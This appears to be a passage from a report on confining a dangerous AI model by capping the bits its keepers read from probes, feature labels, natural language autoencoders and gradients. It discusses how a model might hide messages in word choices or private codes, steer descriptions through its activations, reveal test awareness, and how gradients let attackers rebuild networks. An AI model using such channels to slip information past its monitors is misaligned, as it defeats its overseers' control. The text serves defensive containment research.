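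Mutual information also doesn't depend on whether the reader interprets the verdict correctly. A probe that is wrong 95% of the time also provides 0.71 bits, since anyone who knew this could reverse its verdicts. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained only on honest answers ranked true and false almost perfectly backwards when the model was deceptive. When a model always answers honestly, the true answer and the answer it is about to give are the same, so a probe trained on such examples may learn to track either. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive examples ranked true and false perfectly, so the information was still present in the model's internals when it was deceptive.

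### Scores and directions

Suppose a model has 80 layers, a text has 1,000 tokens, and software reports a 16-bit score for every token at every layer. The report can carry 16 × 80 × 1,000 = 1.28 million bits, as much as 160,000 characters of text.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built probes to detect whether Llama-3.3-70B represents a prompt as a test. They calculated a score for each token at one of the model's 80 layers, averaged the scores and compared the average with a cut-off. As an illustration with realistic sizes, a 1,000-token prompt with 16-bit scores would produce 16,000 bits of token scores, a 16-bit average and a 1-bit verdict.

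The detailed scores were useful, though, because the researchers looked at the highest- and lowest-scoring examples token by token and noticed that the probe sometimes mistook real users' maths questions for benchmark problems. At 16 bits per score, forty examples of 1,000 tokens each would reveal up to 640,000 bits. A summary reveals far less. If the software reports only how many of 1,000 prompts the probe flagged, there are 1,001 possible counts, so the report reveals about 10 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for the separate verdicts.

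Publishing the probe itself releases many bits. For illustration, if each layer has 8,192 activations per token, a probe direction has 8,192 entries, which take 131,072 bits at 16 bits each. Nguyen and colleagues built 480 probes, one per layer for each of six training sets. Publishing that many directions of this size would take about 63 million bits.

Rounding the entries of a direction reduces the number of bits needed to record it. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) sets out a standard way to count those bits. Each entry takes one of at most 2ᵇ values and so needs b bits, the scale needs a few more, and a compression program may shorten the result. In the example above, keeping only the sign of each entry and a single 16-bit scale takes 8,208 bits. If the entries follow a bell curve, the rounded direction has a cosine of about 0.80 with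 the original, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Compression lowers the cap only if the keepers also fix a shorter maximum length for the file, because the cap depends on all the files that could have come out.

The extra precision may not be very useful anyway. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built directions for test awareness from prompts that announced either a test or real use. Directions built with the same wording from separate halves of the examples had a cosine of 0.9995, but directions built with different wordings had a cosine of only 0.37. A copy of a direction that kept only the signs of its components would probably be closer to the original than a full-precision direction built with another researcher's wording.

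### Adaptive queries

Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities if each question splits the remaining possibilities in half. So twenty yes-or-no probe results could be enough to identify one feature among a million.

Braun, Guzmán and Pokutta proved a general limit on this kind of search in *Lower Bounds on the Oracle Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (2014). If no answer provides more than C bits on average, given everything learned so far, the total information gained is at most C bits times the expected number of queries. This holds even if the person asking uses earlier answers to choose each question and to decide when to stop. Identifying one of a million equally likely possibilities with certainty therefore takes at least 19.9 yes-or-no answers on average.

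Someone who chooses each question based on earlier answers can learn faster than someone who fixes the questions in advance, but with unlimited queries the most either can learn is the same. Boreale and Pampaloni (2015) proved this in *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries*. The fixed list may have to be much longer, by a factor of up to the number of different questions available. Their proof assumes that answering one question doesn't change the answers to later ones, which is true of saved activations.

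Suppose researchers want to find the first of 80 layers at which a probe detects some property, and they expect it to remain detectable in all later layers. A list of tests fixed in advance would cover all 80 layers. If they instead query saved activations adaptively, starting in the middle and halving the range after each verdict, they need at most seven verdicts, and the cap falls from 80 bits to 7. If the property does persist, the 80 verdicts also carry less than 7 bits, because only 81 patterns are possible. But a model that could switch the property on and off at each layer could use all 80 bits. Methods for limiting repeated queries are covered in "Setting and enforcing a limit on total output".

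### The choice of what to report

Researchers often try many probes and report the best, and the choice can carry information. Nguyen and colleagues kept the best of 80 layers for each of their six training sets. A report that names the six layers can carry up to 38 bits through that choice, because there are 80⁶ possible combinations. The verdicts of the six chosen probes on one prompt would add only 6 bits.

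Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, measure the information in an analyst's choice of which result to report by the mutual information between that choice and the results that influenced it. The choice carries log₂ m bits if the analyst picks the highest of m results and each is equally likely to be highest, but none if the analyst decides beforehand which result to report. Randomness can reduce the amount: software that picks a layer at random from the ten best of 80 reveals at most log₂(80/10) = 3 bits, whereas picking the single best could reveal 6.3. The min-entropy capacity is also 3 bits, so this reduction holds in the worst case, provided the model can't influence the random numbers.

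Keepers also have to decide whose information to count. A reader of the published report sees six layer numbers and some results, but a researcher who saw all 480 16-bit scores has received up to 7,680 bits. If trusted software chooses the layers and shows neither its choices nor the rejected scores, only the final results count.

Choosing the best result also makes it look better than it is. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example with the property above a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose 80 probes are all useless and each score varies by about 0.02 by chance. By Russo and Zou's bound, the best of them could score as high as 0.56 on average.

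### Whether the result is about the model

A probe is a trained classifier, so it may have learned the task from its training examples without revealing much about the network. In that case, the reader has used part of the bit budget to find out what the probe learned.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify parts of speech. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which every word had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could only succeed by memorizing the tags. A small neural network reached 97.3% accuracy on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, while a linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%. The difference between the two accuracies, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 4.5 points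 for the neural network and 26 for the linear probe, so the linear probe's success is better evidence about ELMo.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues objected to the preference for weak probes. They treat probing as estimating the mutual information between a model's activations and a property. The entropy of the property minus a probe's average prediction penalty, both in bits, is a lower bound on that information, and the best available probe gives the tightest bound. For English, the entropy of a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits, and a probe on the language model BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty. A probe given only the word, without its context, left 0.39 bits, so the context in BERT's activations added 0.16 bits.

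They also proved that a sentence's activations contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself, provided no two sentences produce the same activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) has since proved that this condition holds for the kind of model used in chatbots, and according to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 meets all of the proof's requirements. So if a probe finds that a public article is about chemistry, it has revealed nothing about the article that a careful reader couldn't learn by reading it. Anything new it reveals is about the network, such as how easily the property can be read from its activations, which is closer to what usable information measures. Pimentel and colleagues urged researchers to define this "ease of extraction" but didn't do so themselves.

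Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring probe results in bits. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, and the sender wants to transmit the correct tags in as few bits as possible. The sender can transmit a probe and then only the corrections to its predictions, but the probe's weights count towards the total. For about 950,000 words with 45 possible tags, a plain code needs about 5 million bits. With a probe on ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings, the real tags took 85,000 bits and random tags took 470,000, although the accuracies were fairly close (97.5% and 91.9%). On the embeddings themselves, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the code for the random tags was still much longer.

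These totals measure how much regularity a probe has found, and nobody has to send the tags to a reader. But the part of the code that describes the probe matters for publication, because a probe for a simple regularity can be described in fewer bits. Voita and Titov's figures are theoretical code lengths, so keepers would still have to set a maximum size for the actual file.

### Recent checks on probes

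Control tasks are still a standard check, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), and researchers have adapted them to newer models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model answer correctly without that reasoning. Activations from early steps help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

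But selectivity can be misleading. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity was negative for two measures of sentence structure because memorizing arbitrary labels for words was easier than the real task. Some studies also omit the check. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) relates its learning curves to Voita and Titov's method but includes no control tasks or code lengths.

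Noël's results are the most worrying for a confined model, because its keepers would want to test whether it knows it is being tested. Across 36 combinations of wording, differences between the four models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in test-awareness scores. Depending on the wording, larger models seemed either more or less aware of being tested. Noël doesn't convert this to bits, but if the scores follow a bell curve, the reported reliability of 0.018 means that one score gives about 0.013 bits about how a model compares with the others. In other model families the reliability was as high as 0.263, which would be about 0.2 bits. A 16-bit score could still carry 16 bits of other information.

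Noël also scrambled the labels used to derive a published set of directions, and the resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. A classifier using only word counts separated the test prompts from the real ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Nguyen and colleagues used the same prompts and concluded that their probe, which scored 0.816, had found more than superficial cues, because prompt length and special characters each scored below 0.6. The word-count result weakens that argument, although the classifier had the advantage of training on the correct labels.

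*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which standard methods found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It warns that probes and other tools can produce plausible findings even on networks with random weights, and recommends testing each finding against a specific alternative explanation.

Even a sound probe measures only the information available in a model's activations, which *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes from the smaller amount that the model's output may use. A "no" from a linear probe is also inconclusive, because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, the probe can miss a property that the network encodes nonlinearly.

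### The cheapest report for a question

A report that distinguishes M possible answers needs a cap of at least log₂ M bits. The shortest report therefore gives the answer and leaves out the evidence for it. The table applies this to the examples above.

| Question | Report | Most bits it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Does the probe flag this text? | Verdict | 1 |
| | One of ten score bands | 3.3 |
| | 16-bit score | 16 |
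| Does it flag more than 5% of 1,000 texts? | Verdict | 1 |
| | Number flagged | 10 |
| | Verdict for each text | 1,000 |
| Which of 80 layers first shows the property? | Layer number or "none" | 6.3 |
| | Verdict for each layer | 80 |
| | 16-bit score for each of 1,000 tokens at each layer | 1,280,000 |
| What direction does the probe use? | Signs and one scale | 8,208 |
| | Full direction | 131,072 |

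To use the versions that release fewer bits, researchers have to fix the probe, the texts and the cut-off before they see any results. They can also run control tasks inside the confinement and have the software report only whether the probe beat its control by a set margin, which adds 1 bit.

Other people can't check a verdict released on its own. Noël could reanalyse earlier studies only because two research groups had released their score files, and one had also released its directions. Two of the files stored layers and examples in the opposite order from the rest, and which order was right affected whether test awareness seemed to rise or fall with model size. Instead of releasing such files, keepers could let a second team submit its own checking program to run on the saved activations. If each program returns only "pass" or "fail", ten checks release 10 bits, compared with 131,072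 for one full direction.

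## Counting the bits in feature labels and text descriptions

A probe detects only what its builders chose to look for. Researchers who don't know what to look for need a tool that describes a model's activations in words, and those descriptions can carry far more bits than a probe's verdict.

### Fixed lists and free text

Suppose software shows the reader one label from a fixed list of 1,000. The label carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. This limit is the same for the word "rust" and a 20-word definition, because the reader could have studied the whole list beforehand. One label from a dictionary of a million features carries at most 20 bits.

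Free text has no such list. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token adds up to log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits.

| What the reader sees | Most bits it can carry |
|---|---|
| One label from a list of 1,000 | 10 |
| One label from a dictionary of a million | 20 |
| Ten labels from that dictionary, in no order | 178 |
| 10 tokens of free text | 166 |
| 100 tokens of free text | 1,661 |
| 500 tokens of free text | 8,305 |

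The figures for labels assume that the list of labels reveals nothing about the confined model, which is not true of a dictionary of the model's own features. A million labels of 10 tokens each can carry 166 million bits, and anyone who browses the dictionary may receive much of that before the first experiment. If readers see only the labels that appear in results, the keepers should count each new label as free text, at 166 bits instead of 20.

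Ordinary English carries much less than 16.6 bits per token, because the words before a token make some continuations much more likely than others. Suppose a good language model predicts each token from the ones before it with an average uncertainty of 4 bits. Then 100 tokens of typical prose carry about 400 bits, a quarter of the cap.

That average describes writers who aren't trying to send as much information as possible. A model could send more by choosing unlikely words, and the prose could still look normal. If half of the 100 positions offer two equally natural words, such as "big" and "large", the choices can encode a 50-bit message. The keepers also can't learn much from typical prose about the one description that contains a password or the name of a compound.

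The keepers can turn the average into a cap by enforcing it. Trusted software could compress every description with a fixed program and withhold any that doesn't fit into 400 bits. At most 2⁴⁰¹ − 1 descriptions could pass, and a visible refusal would bring the total to 2⁴⁰¹ outcomes, so the cap would be 401 bits. But a limit set at the average would block roughly half of the honest descriptions, so the keepers would have to set it higher.

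### Where a label's words come from

A large model has too many features for people to label, so researchers have other language models label them. Software runs the studied model on a large collection of texts and saves the passages on which a feature is most active. The labelling model reads those passages and writes a short description of what they have in common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this step "sometimes-difficult" whether a person or a model does it.

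Some of the label's content then comes from the studied model, through the passages, and the rest comes from the labelling model. If all five passages about a feature concern pesticides, the labelling model might write "chemicals that block a nerve enzyme" even though no passage mentions enzymes. The reader can't tell from the label which model the detail about the enzyme came from.

The data processing inequality limits a label's information about the confined model to what the labelling model received. Suppose the keepers fix a collection of 1,000 public passages and show the labelling model the five on which the feature is most active, in no particular order. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five passages from 1,000, so the label carries at most 43 bits about the confined model, however long it is. Showing the passages in order of activity raises the limit to 50 bits. This assumes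 that the labelling model has no other access to the confined model and that nobody uses the confined model to choose the collection.

The limit no longer holds if the confined model wrote the passages. The labelling model can then quote them or follow instructions hidden in them, and only the length of the label limits how much information gets through.

The labelling model's contribution doesn't count towards the 43 bits, but the reader still sees it. It could be wrong or add a dangerous detail to a harmless hint. The starting chance of harm, b, therefore has to cover everything the labelling model might write, which is a good reason to choose a model whose text people already read.

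A short label also leaves things out. The neuron audits quoted in *I Can See Everything* found that even neuron poles with one main function often had small related offshoots. If the keepers release how strongly a labelled feature was active, they also release information about the offshoots missing from its label.

### When a concept carries more than its name

Researchers have measured a similar gap in concept bottleneck models. These networks first score an input on a list of named concepts, such as "black wings", and then use only those scores to make a prediction, such as the species of a bird. The design is supposed to let people see how the scores led to the prediction and correct any that are wrong.

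*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that recommends cancer treatments from a biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts the network scores. Training can push that information into the score for tumour grade because doing so makes the recommendations more accurate, but a doctor who reads the score sees only a grade.

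They measure such leakage by comparing a concept's score ĉ with the true value c. If y is the thing to predict, the concepts-task leakage is

CTL = max(0, (I(ĉ;y) − I(c;y)) / H(y)).

This measure divides the extra information that a concept's score gives about the answer by the answer's entropy. A companion measure does the same for the information that one concept's score gives about the other concepts.

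In one of their illustrations, the answer is "yes" if either of two yes-or-no concepts is present. Suppose each is present half the time, independently of the other. The answer then has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and knowing whether the first concept is present provides 0.31 bits about it. A network scores the first concept 0.9 when it is present, 0.3 when only the second is present, and 0.1 when neither is. Rounding the score always gives the correct value for the first concept, but the unrounded score fully determines the answer. The leakage is (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81, or 0.62.

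Ordinary accuracy scores can miss this leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained pairs of networks that recognised concepts almost equally well, then replaced the concept scores with the true values. In a pair trained on pictures of simple shapes, both networks had 100% concept accuracy. Given the true values, one predicted as well as a network trained on them. The other did 67 percentage points worse, so it had been relying on something else in the scores. The leakage measures distinguished the two networks. Across eight test settings, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

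Leakage was close to zero in networks that rounded each concept to "yes" or "no" before passing it on. Those networks also learned their concepts separately from the final task, so rounding may not be the only reason leakage was low. Rounding alone still limits each concept to 1 bit. The bird pictures came with 112 yes-or-no attributes, so a full set of rounded answers could still carry 112 bits.

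Some researchers think leakage's bad reputation is undeserved. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a network that uses nothing else will be inaccurate. The paper compares two networks that identify birds from 22 named concepts. One had no other information and got 47.6% of species right. The other also had 500 unnamed activations and got 73.3% right, while recognising the named concepts about equally well.

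The second network also responded well when people corrected its concepts, because its training had included predictions made with all the concepts set to their true values. On average, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs for each species matched those of the network without leakage, compared with 4.5 between two copies of that network trained from different random starts. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" when the extra information fills the gaps in the list of concepts and stays separate from the part that people read and correct.

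This is a persuasive case for building networks that way, but it doesn't make their internals safe to release. The 500 unnamed activations are useful because they carry information that no name describes. Using this separation, keepers could release the named part, rounded to "yes" or "no", and keep the rest inside the confinement.

### Natural language autoencoders

An activation verbaliser describes activations in text without using a list of concepts. The best-developed version is the natural language autoencoder, a pair of model copies by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that Anthropic published in May 2026. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation (here the whole list of numbers at one layer for one token) in place of a word in a fixed prompt. The other, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study and rebuilds the activation from the verbaliser's description.

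Training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where h is the original activation, z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to rebuild h. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, adjusting its weights to bring its output closer to h. The verbaliser learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that led to the best rebuilds.

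This objective does not require readable English, and an untrained copy writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that broke off partway and list what a language model would probably be attending to at that point. They trained both copies on these summaries before the main training, and a further penalty kept the verbaliser's style from drifting too far. The summaries add a third source of content to the descriptions. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, and the finished descriptions still follow the summaries' layout of short paragraphs with headings.

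After training on the summaries alone, the two copies recovered 30% to 40% of the variance in activations, and after full training they recovered 60% to 80%. A score of 0% would be no better than always guessing the average activation. These percentages don't measure the share of bits recovered. If a few directions account for most of the variance, a short text can recover most of it and still omit thousands of smaller details.

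Each description is under 500 tokens long, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it can carry up to about 8,300 bits. That is about 6% of the 131,072 bits in an activation with 8,192 entries of 16 bits each, but far more than a one-bit verdict.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that at least some of the content of the descriptions reflects what the model is doing. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they edited the description of its activations to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. The line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

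### False claims and hidden meanings

Descriptions tend to get the theme right and the details wrong, as with the white jacket in the carrot couplet. When the researchers checked descriptions against the input text, they found false claims at what they call a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, but a reader who checks for recurrence by comparing the descriptions of ten tokens may receive 83,000 bits. Software inside the confinement could make the comparison and release only the claims that recur.

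A verbaliser and its reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which the choice of words carries information that a human reader misses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the paragraphs, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse each time, and the gap didn't grow during training. Condensing a description to two or three sentences worsened the reconstruction much more, but it also removes ordinary content. However, in early experiments without the preliminary summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving, and the researchers expect that enough further training would produce a code.

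*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) independently tested a published autoencoder for a smaller model. The results support the earlier finding about the code but are less encouraging about accuracy. The test used the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader. For each of 40 conversations, it compared the real activation with rebuilds from the correct description and from eight descriptions of other conversations. The rebuild from the correct description was closer in all 320 comparisons. Identifying the correct one of nine equally likely candidates takes 3.2 bits, so the text clearly carries information about the activation.

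Denamganaï then had another model change one claim in each description, for instance from trademark law to copyright law, so that it no longer fitted the conversation. The original did better than the altered version only 60.2% of the time in 35 cases. A yes-or-no signal with that accuracy carries about 0.03 bits, and the sample is small enough that the true rate could be 50%. The test also assumes that every original claim is true, but some are probably invented, and in those cases the original may have given the reconstructor no better information than the altered version. Even so, a reader who relies on one specific claim in a description has little evidence for it. The loss from paraphrasing was only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description, so a private code doesn't explain the result.

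Neither set of tests could find a message meant for someone other than the reconstructor. The tests measure how much worse the rebuild gets when the wording changes, and scrambling a sentence that has nothing to do with the activation doesn't make the rebuild worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false claims hurt the rebuild less than deleting true ones, so the descriptions have room for content that training barely constrains. There is no sign that anything uses this room to send messages, but a limit on bits has to include it.

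### Whether descriptions reopen the text channel

Under Lampson's transitivity rule, descriptions written by a copy of the confined model still count as text from a confined model. Reading them instead of the model's own text doesn't lower the limit on how many bits can reach the keepers, because 500 tokens from the verbaliser have the same cap as 500 tokens from the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the text the model is processing. If the model wrote that text, the reader sees parts of what the keepers meant to withhold.

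A further problem is that the copied weights can add facts from anywhere in the model's training to a description of one activation, whether or not the activation encoded them. In one experiment, the researchers examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from earlier work. Its training texts included invented documents about an Oxford study of flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The researchers built the autoencoder from this version and trained it only on generic texts, but its descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, even for prompts as general as "What is your hidden goal?" The researchers point out that the verbaliser's starting weights already contained implicit knowledge of the documents.

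However, a verbaliser's text has a different purpose from a chatbot's, because training rewards descriptions from which the activation can be rebuilt well, not ones that convince a reader. The verbaliser processes one activation at a time, without access to the rest of the conversation, so it has less information for tailoring a message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it may report honestly even when the model itself would lie, because omissions make the rebuild worse. The confined model would have to steer the text through its activations, and current models have shown only limited control over theirs.

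The keepers may also be able to avoid copying the dangerous model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on four models that researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. Verbalisers built for the original models and used unchanged still named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. If this holds for larger differences between models, keepers could use a verbaliser built for an earlier version they trust. However, a verbaliser may just reconstruct the nearby text, including the hints, and guess the word as a person would.

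These points make manipulation through a description less likely than manipulation through the model's own text. They do little to contain dangerous facts, which can leak without any intent and do harm without being tailored to the reader. A verbaliser that works well will describe a weapon design if the model's internals encode one. Keepers should therefore treat free-text descriptions as text from a confined model and count every token a person reads.

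Developers of models already in use face a different choice, since people read those models' text anyway. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are now based on tools that translate activations into text, although Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

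A monitor can use the descriptions without showing them to anyone. To measure whether Claude suspected it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each conversation and had an automatic grader mark the conversation if any description mentioned a test. The 50 descriptions can carry about 415,000 bits, while the mark carries one. The grader agreed with the researchers' judgements on 97% of 186 descriptions. Keepers could run the verbaliser and the grader inside the confinement and release only the mark. A hostile description might fool the grader, but it could change only that one bit.

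The drawback is that a grader checks only for what it has been told to check for, and free-text descriptions are most useful when nobody knows what to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it replied, which led researchers to a batch of training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers. In Anthropic's test with the altered Haiku model, an AI investigator with access to descriptions found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools. Features from a fixed dictionary revealed individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive that connected them.

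Keepers could try to keep some of that advantage by confining the investigator too. It could read any number of descriptions and then choose one of 999 motives that the keepers had listed beforehand, or "none of these", so its report would carry at most 10 bits. If it chose "none of these", the keepers would know that their list was probably incomplete, and they would have to decide whether finding the missing motive was worth reading the text.

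## Counting the bits in gradients and attribution graphs

Probe results and text descriptions show what a model represents. Gradients and attribution graphs measure the effect of one number on another, and researchers use them to find out how the model gets from an input to an output. A gradient can be detailed enough to amount to a copy of the thing under study.

### When one gradient is enough

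The chemistry probe in the rust example scores a text at 0.8 times the first activation plus 0.6 times the third. For every text, the gradient of that score is the probe's direction, (0.8, 0, 0.6), so anyone who sees one gradient knows the whole probe.

Someone who sees only scores can also copy the probe, but needs more queries. Setting one activation to 1 and the rest to 0 gives one entry of the direction, so this small probe takes three queries. A probe on 8,192 activations takes 8,192 scores or one gradient. At 16 bits per number, either route releases 131,072 bits. A limit on bits would therefore restrict both routes equally, unlike a limit on the number of queries.

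### Rebuilding a network from its gradients

Neural networks aren't linear, but many are made of linear pieces. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, used this fact to recover a network with d inputs and one layer of h hidden units, whose output is

f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(Aᵢ·x, 0).

Here Aᵢ is the list of weights leading into unit i, and wᵢ is the weight leading out of it. A unit is on when its weighted input is positive and off otherwise. The gradient equals the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the units that are on, so it changes only when a unit switches on or off.

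Suppose f(x) = 2 max(x₁, 0) + 3 max(x₂, 0). At the input (1, −1) only the first unit is on, and the gradient is (2, 0). At (1, 1) both are on, and the gradient is (2, 3). The difference, (0, 3), is the second unit's contribution.

The algorithm picks a random line through the space of inputs and searches it for points where the gradient changes. It compares the gradients at the ends and the middle of a stretch of the line, keeps a half whose ends have different gradients, and repeats until the ends are so close that probably only one unit switches between them. After h searches, one per unit, it has every unit's contribution except for the sign, which depends on whether the unit was switching on or off. Another 2h queries determine the signs. With high probability, about h log h queries recover a network that computes exactly the same function.

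The proof assumes that each unit's incoming weights have length 1, that no two units have parallel weights, and that no unit's weights are a linear combination of the others'. The first two conditions only fix how the network is written down, but the third means there can't be more hidden units than inputs. Language models usually don't meet the third condition, and they also have many layers.

Nobody could do much better, because a network with 1,000 inputs and 100 hidden units has 100,100 weights, and a query that returns an output and its gradient supplies only 1,001 numbers. Specifying the weights therefore takes at least 100 such queries. A query that returns only an output supplies one number, so at least 100,100 of those are needed. Gradients reduce the number of queries by a factor of roughly the number of inputs, but the number of bits needed stays almost the same. Milli and colleagues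 also give a version of the algorithm that uses only outputs and estimates each gradient from about d of them, where d is the number of inputs.

They then tried a cruder method on image classifiers, training a copy to match the original's outputs and gradients on sample images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. Copying the same kind of network trained on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, took 100 queries instead of 10,000. For the larger networks VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold.

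These savings also change when measured in bits. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if each gradient covers one class, ten gradients contain 7,840 numbers. A thousand plain outputs, with ten class scores each, contain 10,000 numbers in total. For CIFAR10, whose images have 3,072 values, 100 gradients contain about three times as many numbers as 10,000 plain outputs.

A reader who collected enough gradients from a confined model could therefore rebuild it outside the confinement. A bit limit makes an exact copy of a large model infeasible. At 16 bits each, 70 billion weights take up 1.12 trillion bits, more than a million times a budget of one million bits. Imitating one skill might take far fewer bits. The MNIST copy worked well after 7,840 numbers, although the original almost certainly had many more weights.

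The full gradient of one language model prediction with respect to 8,192 activations for each of 1,000 tokens at a single layer contains 131 million bits. If researchers only want to know which ten tokens mattered most, software can report them in 78 bits.

### What later attacks add

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) compares 25 studies of attacks that use explanations of a model's decisions. Thirteen of the studies are about copying the model, and the rest are mostly about identifying or reconstructing private data. The strongest later evidence on gradients comes from MEGEX, an attack that trains a copy without any of the original's data. On CIFAR-10, the copy reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries with gradients, while a similar attack without gradients needed 20 million. By the same rough count as before, the 2.5 million gradients contain nearly 40 times as many numbers as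 the 20 million outputs.

Smoothing a gradient gives unreliable protection. Milli and colleagues found that averaging gradients over slightly altered images, a method called SmoothGrad, made practically no difference to their attack. Smoothed gradients were useful to MEGEX on two sets of images but less so on CIFAR-10. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) reports more success against attacks that guess whether an image was in the training data. Clipping extreme values, masking some entries and adding noise cut this leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. But a defence that works against one attack may fail against another. Oksuz and colleagues cite a study in which small changes to the explanations lowered the accuracy of a model-copying attack by less than one percentage point.

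Explanations can also reveal the input. One surveyed study exactly reconstructed a private input to a linear regression model from its Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features that produced it. As with a verbaliser's descriptions, this matters most if the confined model wrote the input.

Oksuz and colleagues decline to rank the attacks, because the studies differ in what the attacker knows and often change several things at once. They point out that "one query" has no fixed meaning, since one request may make the system run the model many times, and one gradient may contain thousands of numbers. They recommend reporting the size and precision of every response. Keepers need the same information to count bits. The evidence comes mostly from work on image and tabular data, with very little on language models.

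Copying deep networks exactly is still hard. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that in three of five test networks, the attack could not recover a few of the weights, however many points it examined. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) calls its experiments "assisted extraction" because several stages use gradients, hidden activations and some of the true weights. Researchers who study a model's internals handle the same kinds of data, so the difficulty of attacks from outside gives little assurance to keepers who release that data.

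### An explanation as a message

Some popular explanation tools, including LIME and KernelSHAP, don't need gradients. They hide random parts of an input, record how the output changes, and use many such trials to work out which parts mattered. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) treats this as communication over a noisy line, where the message is the set of parts that mattered and each trial is one use of the line.

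If k of d features matter and every combination is equally likely, naming the right ones takes

log₂(d choose k) bits,

where "d choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things from d. Picking the five words that matter in a 1,000-word text takes 43 bits. Dividing this by the number of trials T gives the rate R, the number of bits that each trial has to supply on average.

The line also has a capacity C, the most information that one trial can give about the explanation. If the output is a weighted sum of the visible features plus random noise, and the weights follow bell curves, a trial supplies

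½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance) bits.

With a signal variance 15 times the noise variance, this is 2 bits, so 43 bits take at least 22 trials.

Karakaya and Ercetin adapt a classic theorem about noisy channels to show that with too few trials (R greater than C), the chance of getting the set wrong is at least 1 − e^(−AT), where A is a positive constant that depends on the channel. As the problem and the number of trials grow together, failure becomes nearly certain. This holds even if the researcher chooses each trial based on earlier ones and has unlimited computing power. They also argue that when R is below C and the output really is a noisy weighted sum, an exhaustive search over all possible sets almost always finds the right one given enough trials.

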